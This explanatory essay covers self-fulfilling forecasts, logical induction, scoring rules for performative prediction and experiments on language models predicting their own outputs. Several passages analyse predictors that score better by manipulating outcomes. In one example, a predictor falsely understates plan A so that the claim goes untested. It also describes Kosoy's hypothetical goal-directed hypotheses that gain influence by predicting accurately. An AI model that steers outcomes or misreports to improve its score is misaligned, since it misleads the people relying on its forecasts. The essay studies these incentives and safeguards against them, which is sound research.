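If the machine prints 0.7 for the first claim, the claim is true, so 0.7 was too low. If it prints 0.2, the claim is false, so 0.2 was too high. Only 1 and 0 are exactly right. The second claim has no exactly right answer, because printing 0 makes it true and printing 1 makes it false.

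Any number would be a correct prediction for the lamp. If a machine always printed 0.3, the lamp would be lit about 30% of the time, so the machine's record would look excellent even though it had no information about anything.

The box in the last row works against every forecast, as Ismael's does. It still has a consistent forecast because its response has no jump, unlike the response in the second row.

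A machine that must print a number for the second claim can only print a wrong one. Under the squared penalty from the bank example, its best option is 0.5, which makes the claim false and gives a penalty of 0.25. Printing 0.49 would make the claim true but raise the penalty to 0.2601. So the machine can print 0.5 while knowing that the claim is false.

### Probabilities set like market prices

Checking one claim at a time is easy, but a predictor may have to assign probabilities to many claims at once, including some about those same probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that can do this. The paper deals with uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Calculation alone can settle the question, but a reasoner that hasn't done the calculation might sensibly say 10%. Standard probability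 theory does not allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of any mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A predictor halfway through a deterministic computation is in a similar position, since its output is also fixed by a calculation it hasn't finished.

Their test for such an algorithm is based on a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm sets a price for the shares, and a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Polynomial time here means that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed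 power of n.

This test forces the prices to reflect any pattern a fast program can find. If the algorithm kept underpricing a recognisable family of theorems, a trader could buy them and collect $1 each time the prover proved one.

Mathematical sentences can describe computer programs, so some of them are about the algorithm's own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved two theorems about these.

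The first is the self-knowledge theorem, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call it. Take a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out quickly. Write P(φ) for today's price of today's sentence φ, choose limits a and b, and allow a small margin δ, which may shrink towards zero as the days pass. Then there is an error ε, also shrinking towards zero, such that:

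- if P(φ) lies between a + δ and b − δ, the price of "P(φ) is between a and b" is above 1 − ε;
- if P(φ) lies below a − δ or above b + δ, the price of that sentence is below ε.

Suppose the limits are 0.7 and 0.8 and the margin is 0.01. If today's price is 0.75, a logical inductor that has run long enough assigns a probability near 1 to the price being within the limits. If the price is 0.65, it assigns a probability near 0. If the price is 0.705, which is within 0.01 of the lower limit, the theorem guarantees nothing, so it establishes accurate self-knowledge only to limited precision.

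The second theorem, paradox resistance, covers the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below p", for any fixed p between 0 and 1. Its price tends to p as the days pass.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a brain scanner that can read a person's beliefs precisely. Someone is asked how confident she is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, her confidence in this claim will be below 80%. If she became sure the claim was true, her confidence would be above 80% and the claim would be false, but if she became sure it was false, her confidence would be below 80% and the claim would be true. Her confidence swings up and down until it is so close to 80% that she cannot tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that level.

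On any single day the price is wrong, because the sentence is either true or false and a price near 0.8 is neither 1 nor 0. In the long run, though, the share of these sentences that turn out true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, and no fast trader can find a way to profit from the difference between the price and the truth on individual days.

### How the algorithm avoids looking ahead

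Today's prices depend on what the traders do, and what the traders do depends on today's prices. The algorithm breaks this circle by solving for both together:

1. It combines the traders into one large trader, with a budget for each.
2. It considers a candidate list of prices and works out what the large trader would buy and sell at those prices.
3. It accepts the list if the trader could gain almost nothing from those trades, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Otherwise it tries another list.

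An acceptable list of prices always exists. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for a list close enough to this one that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to no more than $1 over all time.

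Suppose there is only one trader, and the sentence is "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". At a price v, the trader orders 10(0.5 − v) shares, where a negative order is a sale. It buys one share at 0.4, sells one at 0.6, and orders nothing only at 0.5. If it instead bought one share at every price below 0.5 and sold one at every other price, no price would be stable. This is why the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price.

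The same search produces self-knowledge. Let A be any sentence, and let S be "today's price of A is between 0.7 and 0.8". Suppose a candidate list has A at 0.75 and S at 0.3. A trader that can read the list can see that S would be true if these prices became official, so it would buy S. In a simple market where this trader sets the price, the algorithm has to reject the list and look for one in which S costs almost $1. When the search ends, the algorithm gets a price for A and near-certainty about that price at the same time.

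The algorithm reads only candidate prices, which are intermediate results of its own calculation, and never the official prices before they exist. Maxwell's time-travel argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that a predictor can have this kind of self-knowledge. But the algorithm is also very different from Maxwell's plain predictor, because it checks possible outputs against their consequences, and he thought a plain predictor would lack the extra machinery to do that.

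The search still has to select among several answers. For example, if the sentence is "today's price of this sentence is at least 0.5" and the only trader orders 10(v − 0.5) shares at price v, the trader makes no profit at prices of 0, 0.5 or 1. The algorithm accepts the first list that passes, so the price can depend on the order in which a programmer arranged the candidates. A price of 0.5 is also an inconsistent forecast, because it would make the sentence true.

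A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to claims about its own later probabilities. The probability it assigns to a sentence today tends towards its current expectation of the probability it will assign later, much as van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires. Paradoxical sentences are an exception, such as "the probability assigned to this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". A logical inductor assigns this sentence a very low probability given that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5, because the sentence would then be false. It assigns roughly 0.5 given only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

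All these guarantees hold only in the limit, as the number of days grows without end, so they give an operator who asks one question at 9:00 no assurance about the answer at 9:10. No program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a theorem, because anyone with such a program could use it to decide whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and is not for practical use. The theorems do establish that a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities without contradiction.

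### Caie's case for incoherent credences

The contradiction returns when precision is unlimited. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5.

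Suppose Alice always knows her exact credence that she will be promoted. If it is 0.5 or more, she knows that she will not be promoted, so her credence should be 0. If it is below 0.5, she knows that she will be promoted, so her credence should be 1. She therefore cannot both know her credences perfectly and follow the rules of probability. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its estimates of its own probabilities are unreliable very close to the threshold, and the probability it assigns to such a sentence ends up there.

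Michael Caie argued in 2013 that Alice should give up the rules of probability. A well-known argument for those rules is that credences ought to be accurate, and for any credences that break the rules, there are others that would be more accurate however the world turned out. Caie objected that when Alice's credences affect what happens, she should judge any credences only by how accurate they would be if she held them.

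We again measure inaccuracy by squared differences. Alice has one credence that she will be promoted and another that she will not. The rules require them to add up to 1, and the best she can do within the rules is 0.5 for each. She is then not promoted, and her total penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she has a credence of 0.5 in promotion and 1 in no promotion, she is still not promoted, but the penalty is only 0.25. No other pair does better, because any credence in promotion below 0.5 gets her promoted and gives a penalty above 0.25 by itself. Under Caie's rule, Alice should therefore have credences that add up to 1.5.

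Caie also attacked van Fraassen's argument from calibration, another defence of the rules. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains that credences are calibrated, roughly, if they match how often claims of the same type are true. If Alice's promotion is the only claim of its type, that frequency must be 0 or 1. She cannot match it, because she is promoted if her credence is 0 and not promoted if it is 1. The paradox-resistance theorem suggests that the difficulty is smaller for a long series of such claims, where a reasoner can match the frequency even while getting every single case wrong.

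Betting doesn't help Alice either. Suppose she bets at odds that match her credence, and a bookmaker knows her credence. If it is 0.5, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if she is promoted. She is not promoted, so she loses 50p. If it is 0.4, the bookmaker buys the same ticket from her for 40p. She is promoted and has to pay £1, so she loses 60p. Campbell-Moore responds that people in this situation should not bet according to their credences.

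Campbell-Moore also rejects Caie's rule for accuracy because it has strange consequences. It can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. If we score Alice on "I will be promoted" and on "I will be promoted and I will be promoted", then by the same arithmetic her best credences are 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The rule's recommendations also depend on how one measures inaccuracy.

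Campbell-Moore proposes that Alice should judge possible credences using the credences she already has. If she now has a credence of 0.5 in promotion, the expected penalty for a credence of x is 0.5x² + 0.5(1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 0.5. Her current credence then looks best to her, and she can follow the rules of probability. But she must not use the knowledge that a credence of exactly 0.5 has already lost her the promotion. That seems a serious drawback for a person who knows her own mind perfectly, but a minor one for a reasoner that knows its credences only approximately.

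A predictor can avoid the problem more easily, because the operator's claim "the number you print is below 0.5" is about the printed number, whereas Alice's boss responds to her actual credence. A machine trained to minimise its penalty would print 0.5 for this claim and, if asked separately, 1 for the claim that the same number is at least 0.5. Caie's rule gives Alice the same figures, but the machine's figures are only outputs. Its internal credences can be 0 in the first claim and 1 in the second, which is coherent and correct. Caie's argument describes the best-scoring outputs well, but it does not show that a predictor's credences must be incoherent when the claim is about its output.

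Other replies change what self-knowledge or rationality requires. Campbell-Moore's earlier paper, *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), makes the self-knowledge requirement consistent by stating it in terms of truth, within a theory that lets some paradoxical sentences be neither true nor false. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about such sentences. A machine could similarly print nothing. If Ismael's oracle leaves its display blank when someone asks whether the answer about to be displayed is "no", it has made no false statement, and anyone watching can see that the correct answer is "no".

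## Checking whether the forecast can still bring itself about

A newspaper that pays for bank forecasts wants a number rather than a blank display, and printing that number may affect depositors whether or not the predictor foresaw the number. Maxwell concluded that a predictor that doesn't know its own output will not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. But his time-travel argument supports only the claim that the predictor doesn't know its output. His conclusion fails if a predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast without foreseeing it or searching for it.

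### The analyst's search

Maxwell supports this with his example of the stock analyst, who drops a column that publication would make false and looks for one that would stay true. If w(c) is what happens after investors read column c, the analyst wants a column for which w(c) = c. A plain predictor doesn't search this way, and Maxwell saw no contradiction in it forecasting that it will not make the forecast it is about to make.

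He is right that the search is an addition. But the analyst is only one example of how a forecaster can arrive at a column that stays true, and there may be other ways.

Demski had warned that a system without the search might still converge on consistent forecasts. He added that it might instead keep giving inconsistent ones forever, depending on how it learns and on the situation. His example of convergence was a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do what it predicts. The forecasts make the person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine then learns the new pattern, especially the forecasts that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. This moves them towards a fixed point even though neither is looking for one.

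### Asking the same question every day

Maxwell himself described a simpler route in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. Suppose the newspaper prints a 10% chance of failure on Monday, for the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. On Tuesday the machine finds Monday's forecast in its data, works out that depositors who have read it give the bank a 16% chance of failing, and prints 16%. The forecasts then run

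0.1, 0.16, 0.196, 0.218, 0.231, …

These are the same steps as in the nested simulation, but spread over days. The tenth forecast is within 0.2 percentage points of the consistent one. The machine doesn't know on any day what it will print that day.

Repetition does not always lead to a consistent forecast. When the forecast is a single number, repetition that starts near a consistent forecast approaches it if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. The box that flashes green with probability 1 − p has a slope of exactly −1, so a machine that starts at 30% prints 70%, then 30% again, and never reaches the consistent 50%. For the newspaper's bank, the slope at 60% is about 1.2, so forecasts near 60% move away from it, towards 10% or 90%.

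The machine doesn't need to have access to its own past forecasts either. Maxwell considered two predictors with no knowledge of themselves that each receive the other's forecasts. If they take turns answering the bank question, they produce the same sequence. He also considered Demski's suggestion that a predictor might predict the whole sequence and print its end point at once. If the forecast described the steps in enough detail, people could at least see where it was heading and intervene.

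### Learning from outcomes without suspecting any influence

A predictor can also drift without seeing any past forecasts, because the outcomes it learns from already reflect those forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy gave a small model of this in her comment on Maxwell's post. Her predictor draws one outcome at random, according to its own probabilities, instead of stating a probability. Someone who wants to know what the next president will say at the inauguration cannot use a list of probabilities for every possible speech, and the most likely speech may be quite atypical.

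The model has only two outcomes, A and B. If the predictor says "A", A happens with probability 99%. If it says "B", B is certain to happen. The predictor doesn't know that its forecasts affect the outcome. It assumes that A has the same chance in every round, starts with some credence in every range of values for that chance, and updates by Bayes's rule.

Suppose it currently says "B" in a fraction b of the rounds. Outcome B then happens in a fraction

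b + 0.01(1 − b),

which is greater than b unless b is already 1. If it says "B" half the time, for example, B happens 50.5% of the time. The predictor concludes that B is slightly commoner than it thought, says "B" slightly more often, and ends up always predicting B. By then its forecasts are perfect, and its belief that B always happens fits every recent observation.

Kosoy's result concerns the limit, which may be extremely far away. A learner that weights all past rounds equally adjusts less and less as its record grows. To halve its expected estimate for A, it needs about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as it already has, and until then luck in the early rounds affects the estimate far more than the drift does. If saying "A" made A only 60% likely, the learner would need fewer than six times as many rounds as it already has. In the original model, a learner that gives each new round 1% of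 the weight would halve its expected estimate in about 6,900 rounds. So the model shows that drift doesn't require self-knowledge, but whether anyone would notice the drift depends on how unequal the two influences are and how fast the learner forgets.

Kosoy also described a more speculative danger. Some of the hypotheses a very powerful predictor considers might describe intelligent agents with their own goals. Such an agent could predict accurately so that the predictor gave its hypothesis more weight, then make a prediction designed to change the world in its favour. If that prediction fulfilled itself, the predictor would give the hypothesis even more weight.

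### Fixed records and live results

Training can reward a forecast's influence only if it uses live results rather than a fixed record, a distinction Finnveden draws. Many current forecasting systems use a fixed record. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a language model on more than 2,100 questions that the prediction market Polymarket had already resolved. The model searched the web for evidence, and filters removed anything published after each question's cutoff. Its forecasts could not change outcomes that had already happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a live alternative, in which agents forecast from a rolling stream of questions and earn rewards once the outcomes are known, though this can reward influence only if someone reads the forecasts.

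Maxwell classed live training as reinforcement learning and set it aside, but Afifi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a fixed record. The method's name therefore matters less than whether the forecasts come before the outcomes and can affect them.

When they can, the result depends on how the training method calculates its adjustments. Finnveden was fairly confident that an algorithm that "just tries things until something works" would end up looking for fixed points. He found ordinary gradient descent harder to assess, because it treats the data as constant. Oesterheld and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result:

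- **Gradient descent on observed outcomes** nudges the forecast towards whatever happened. For the bank, the average nudge is proportional to f(p) − p, which is positive below 25% and negative above it. Training settles at the consistent forecast.
- **Trial and error on scores** tries different forecasts and favours those that score best. Those scores include the effects of the forecasts, so under a squared penalty training moves towards 0%, the best-scoring announcement for this bank.

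Afifi and colleagues used a method of the second kind. It is harmless on resolved questions, but would reward influence if developers applied it to live forecasts that people act on. Developers can also introduce trial and error without meaning to, for example by training several predictors with gradient descent and keeping whichever scores best in use. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection as one way a predictor might unintentionally come to exploit its influence. Another is that the predictor itself might search for high-scoring forecasts.

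Training on a fixed record does not guarantee that a model will ignore the effects of its own forecasts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model trained on history has never influenced its training data, so training gives it no reason to account for its own influence. Training gives it no reason to ignore that influence either. The record probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and the model might apply the same reasoning to itself when asked about the future. Maxwell's "default" is therefore a guess about how training will generalise, which his argument about time travel cannot settle.

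### Belief in another predictor that is never wrong

In his follow-up, Maxwell described a route that depends on the predictor's belief about another forecaster. Suppose a regulator's predictor drafts a story about the coming month and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. The predictor believes that the newspaper's AI will publish a forecast about the bank and that this AI's probabilities are always right.

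A draft in which the AI prints 40% is implausible, because the AI would be wrong. The regulator's predictor changes the AI's forecast to match what would happen, and repeats this until the two agree. A first draft of 40% ends up as a story in which the AI prints 10%, while a first draft of 70% ends up at 90%. If the regulator publishes the result, depositors may make it come true.

The regulator's predictor can do all of this without knowing that it exists, so keeping it ignorant of itself would not help. When a reader asked for details, Maxwell conceded that the process might get stuck, since each change that makes one part of a story more plausible can make another part less plausible. He still thought that a good search would tend to find a consistent story, because such stories are among the most plausible. A predictor could also write a million drafts, each with a different forecast,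 and discard those in which the forecast turned out false, leaving only self-fulfilling forecasts.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

A reward for accuracy does not generally favour consistent forecasts, as the squared penalty in the bank example showed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared penalty into two parts:

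(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part is the error in the forecast, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probability. Any forecaster can reduce the first part, but only one who can influence the event can reduce the second, by making the event easier to predict.

| Bank | Announced chance | True chance | Error | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
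|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p | 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| The newspaper's bank | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The newspaper's bank | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The newspaper's bank | 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The false announcement of 0% happens to protect the first bank, but the best-scoring announcement for the newspaper's bank is that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it scores well because a near-certain run is easier to predict than anything else the AI could bring about.

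Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response function with only mild influence and exactly one consistent forecast, where some other forecast scores better. Their proof starts with an event that follows the forecast exactly, like the lamp that lights with whatever probability the machine prints. Every forecast is then consistent, but some score better because they leave less uncertainty. If the event follows the forecast slightly less closely, only one forecast remains consistent, but a better-scoring one keeps most of its advantage. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast for a randomly chosen smooth response function has zero probability of being consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

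To estimate the size of the error, researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions for a question with five possible outcomes. Their program found the best-scoring forecast in 948 cases. The straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities, each treated as a list of five numbers, averaged 0.100, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.042 to 0.138. These are toy examples, and nobody knows whether real response functions look like them.

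For questions with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a consistent one. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability, so an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only cents near one half. If several forecasts are consistent, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can achieve the same closeness for questions with three or more outcomes.

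### Comparing the safeguards

Checking past forecasts against outcomes may not reveal the problem. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however the forecasts influence events, even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how likely the event is. One example is the road that jams 90% of the time after a forecast below 50%, and 10% of the time otherwise. If a service alternates between forecasts of 49% and 50%, the road will jam half the time, so the service's record will look excellent when similar forecasts are grouped together, even though each forecast is off by at least 40 points.

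A good record can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger in medicine. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, the deaths that follow will seem to confirm the forecast.

**Static data.** Freezing the data and keeping the current forecast out of it prevents feedback during a single forecast, but doesn't remove the influence of earlier forecasts already in the data. Suppose the newspaper has printed "10%" about similar banks for years, and 10% of them have had runs. A plain predictor will learn this rate and print 10% again. If the newspaper had always printed "90%", the same predictor would have learned to print 90%.

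**Barring the reuse of past forecasts** stops the predictor's answer from rising day by day from 10% towards 25%, but only if the operator also removes indirect traces of them. These could include a news report about Monday's forecast, another machine's answer to it or a sudden rise in withdrawals. The rule does not affect Kosoy's learner, which uses only outcomes.

**Questions that assume people ignore the forecast.** Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the forecast, took no action, and also ignored every other predictor with a reputation for being right. This addresses the cause more directly, because an ignored forecast has no effect. But the answer may stop being right once someone publishes it. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example would have a 30% chance of a run without any forecast. If the newspaper prints that number, the chance falls to 24.6%.

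People are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor. If a predictor is asked to assume that they will, Hubinger and colleagues worry that it would look for a strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control. They prefer that people commit beforehand to ignoring the output whenever a random draw comes up a certain way, and then ask the predictor what would happen after such a draw. If developers score the predictor only on those occasions, it gains nothing from influencing people. But other predictors might still guess the unread output and act on the guess. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about this approach and have somewhat more hope for questions about worlds without powerful AI systems. They also consider asking only about the past, which a forecast cannot affect, though this would make the predictor much less useful.

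| Route to a self-fulfilling forecast | Static data | No reuse of past forecasts | Assuming people ignore the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking repeatedly | Does not stop it | Stops it if indirect traces go too | Stops it |
| Learning from outcomes | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it if the predictor learns only from ignored forecasts |
| Live training on scores | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it if developers score only ignored forecasts |
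| Belief in another predictor | Does not stop it | Helps only if the belief came from that record | Stops it if people ignore the other predictor too |

Maxwell next asked what would happen if people took a given action. Boeken and colleagues show that such a question can have a correct answer even when a plain forecast can't be correct. In their simplified example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases, and a forecast of few cases leads people not to distance, so there are many. Both forecasts are wrong. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever people decide, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through that decision.

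The predictor may still gain by influencing which action people choose. Suppose a regulator can rescue a bank with plan A, which works 50% of the time, or plan B, which works 25% of the time. An honest predictor leads the regulator to choose A and has an expected squared penalty of 0.25. If it falsely says that A works only 20% of the time, the regulator chooses B, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.1875 and leaves the false claim about A untested.

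Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the error, not the remaining uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, the operator must see at least two outcomes for the same forecast and action, but a single bank fails only once. Even then, the predictor would not be penalised for lying about plan A, because its forecast for plan B was correct.

Hudson instead has two or more predictors compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. An easier question helps them all equally, so the advantage cancels out. Suppose two predictors both claim that plan A works only 20% of the time, and the regulator acts on the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, the regulator chooses A. The honest predictor's expected penalty is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest predictor scores better. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium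 the regulator takes the best action and all the predictors describe that action honestly. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, predictors trained this way were more accurate across all the actions, and their forecasts led to better decisions.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If the rival doesn't know them and always predicts 50%, its penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting this constant does not change the other predictor's incentives, so it again gains by steering the regulator towards plan B.

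## Testing whether language models know their answers early

Researchers can now measure how well a predictor models its own output, a question Maxwell and Hubinger could only argue about in 2019. Many language models have public weights, so anyone can stop one partway through an answer, look at the numbers it has computed so far, and compare them with the rest of the answer.

### One token at a time

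A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model converts the text so far into an internal state, a long list of numbers that it recomputes layer by layer, and uses the last layer to score every possible next token. The scores give probabilities, which a program uses to pick one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

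Suppose a model has written "The chance that the bank will fail is" and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "25", 0.3 to "20" and 0.1 to "30" as the next token. A random draw then picks one. Before the draw, the model can compute the odds but not the result, because the random number comes from outside it. An operator can also turn the randomness off, so that the program always picks the most probable token. The result is then in effect fixed as "25" as soon as the model has computed the odds.

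Maxwell's static-data condition holds for a single step of this cycle, because the text doesn't change while the model computes one set of probabilities and doesn't yet contain the token the program will pick. But it fails over a whole answer. By the time the model writes the percent sign, "25" is already part of its input. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a remark such as "this looks like about 25%" can enter the input hundreds of tokens before the forecast. The time-travel argument still applies to each token, but a model can have plenty of evidence about the later ones.

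That leaves open whether the model has finished computing its answer early or its internal state only supports a good guess. Either way, the model may or may not be able to use this information, for example by reporting it when asked.

### Predicting a reply in a separate run

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can report facts about their own replies. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question, such as what the second character of the model's reply would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. In a separate run, they gave the model the prompt alone and checked whether its prediction matched its reply. They asked for a property of the reply because a model could produce the reply itself just by ignoring the words around the prompt. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

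Without extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Such an improvement could come entirely from patterns in the examples. To check this, a second model was trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

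| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so neither was the better predictor overall. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

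Another experiment changed the behaviour the model had learned to predict. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. Where this changed GPT-4o's replies, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have predicted the old reply more often.

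Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. When asked for the second letter of its reply to the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute the reply "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This is close to Hubinger's idea of a predictor that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer replies, since a model can't work through a whole story in the single step before it answers. They couldn't beat the simple baseline when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply.

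The advantage also disappeared on some questions with short answers. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

In this experiment, the model predicts a reply from a separate run, so the prediction can't affect that reply. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model foreseeing the answer it is currently producing. The model is much like the operator with a fast copy of the predictor. When self-prediction succeeds, though, the model does use information about its own behaviour, which it may get by computing the hypothetical reply on the spot.

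### Criticisms and later tests

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder's models predicted themselves better than equally informed outsiders did. They object to calling this introspection in a strong sense, because a model could do it by rerunning its own calculation, without representing anything about its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and finds no proof of explicit awareness. The objection seems right, but it matters little for self-fulfilling forecasts, because Bunthut's machine could make them without recognising itself.

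More seriously, later tests often fail to find the advantage at all. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Adding a misleading statement to one school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, but when asked, GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would not change. Training improved such predictions, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could. An advantage for self-prediction did appear in one other pair of models.

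Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also trained models to predict the effects of edits, using unexpected behaviour found mostly in real conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports the same result for predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. Across five model families, no model judged its own correctness consistently better than another model did.

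*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite view. It gave Qwen3-8B and Llama equivalent training in predicting what Qwen would output after its internal states were altered or parts of its input were removed. Qwen predicted these outputs better than Llama did.

The disagreement may arise because a single simulated reply is enough to answer Binder's questions, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires comparing two replies, or even two sets of replies. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because it doesn't fit Qwen's advantage on questions about removed input.

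Models do even worse when the questions are about broad tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, then measured how often they did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the answers correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.28. The self-reports were therefore guesses about AI systems, with no sign of special knowledge about the particular model. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted.

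### Predicting success before the first word

Researchers can also look for early knowledge without asking the model anything about itself. They train a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact from the internal state. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They recorded the internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written a single token, and worked as follows:

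1. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately for those it got wrong.
2. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gave a direction in the space of possible states.
3. They scored each new question by how far its state lay in that direction.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They trained the probe on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

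| Questions used for testing | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The probe works well for trivia and sums, but it is close to useless for word problems that take several steps.

The good scores show that the probe can make a good guess about whether the model's answer will be right, but not that the model has already computed that answer. Someone can be confident that they know the capital of Peru before the name comes to mind. Part of the score may also reflect how hard the question is for any model. On trivia, a classifier that saw only the question's text did better than the probe for five of the six models. But the probe usually did better on the other factual questions and simple arithmetic, so the internal state probably contains some information about what this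 particular model knows.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues switched off random sampling. They point out that with sampling on, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, so no probe could predict every result.

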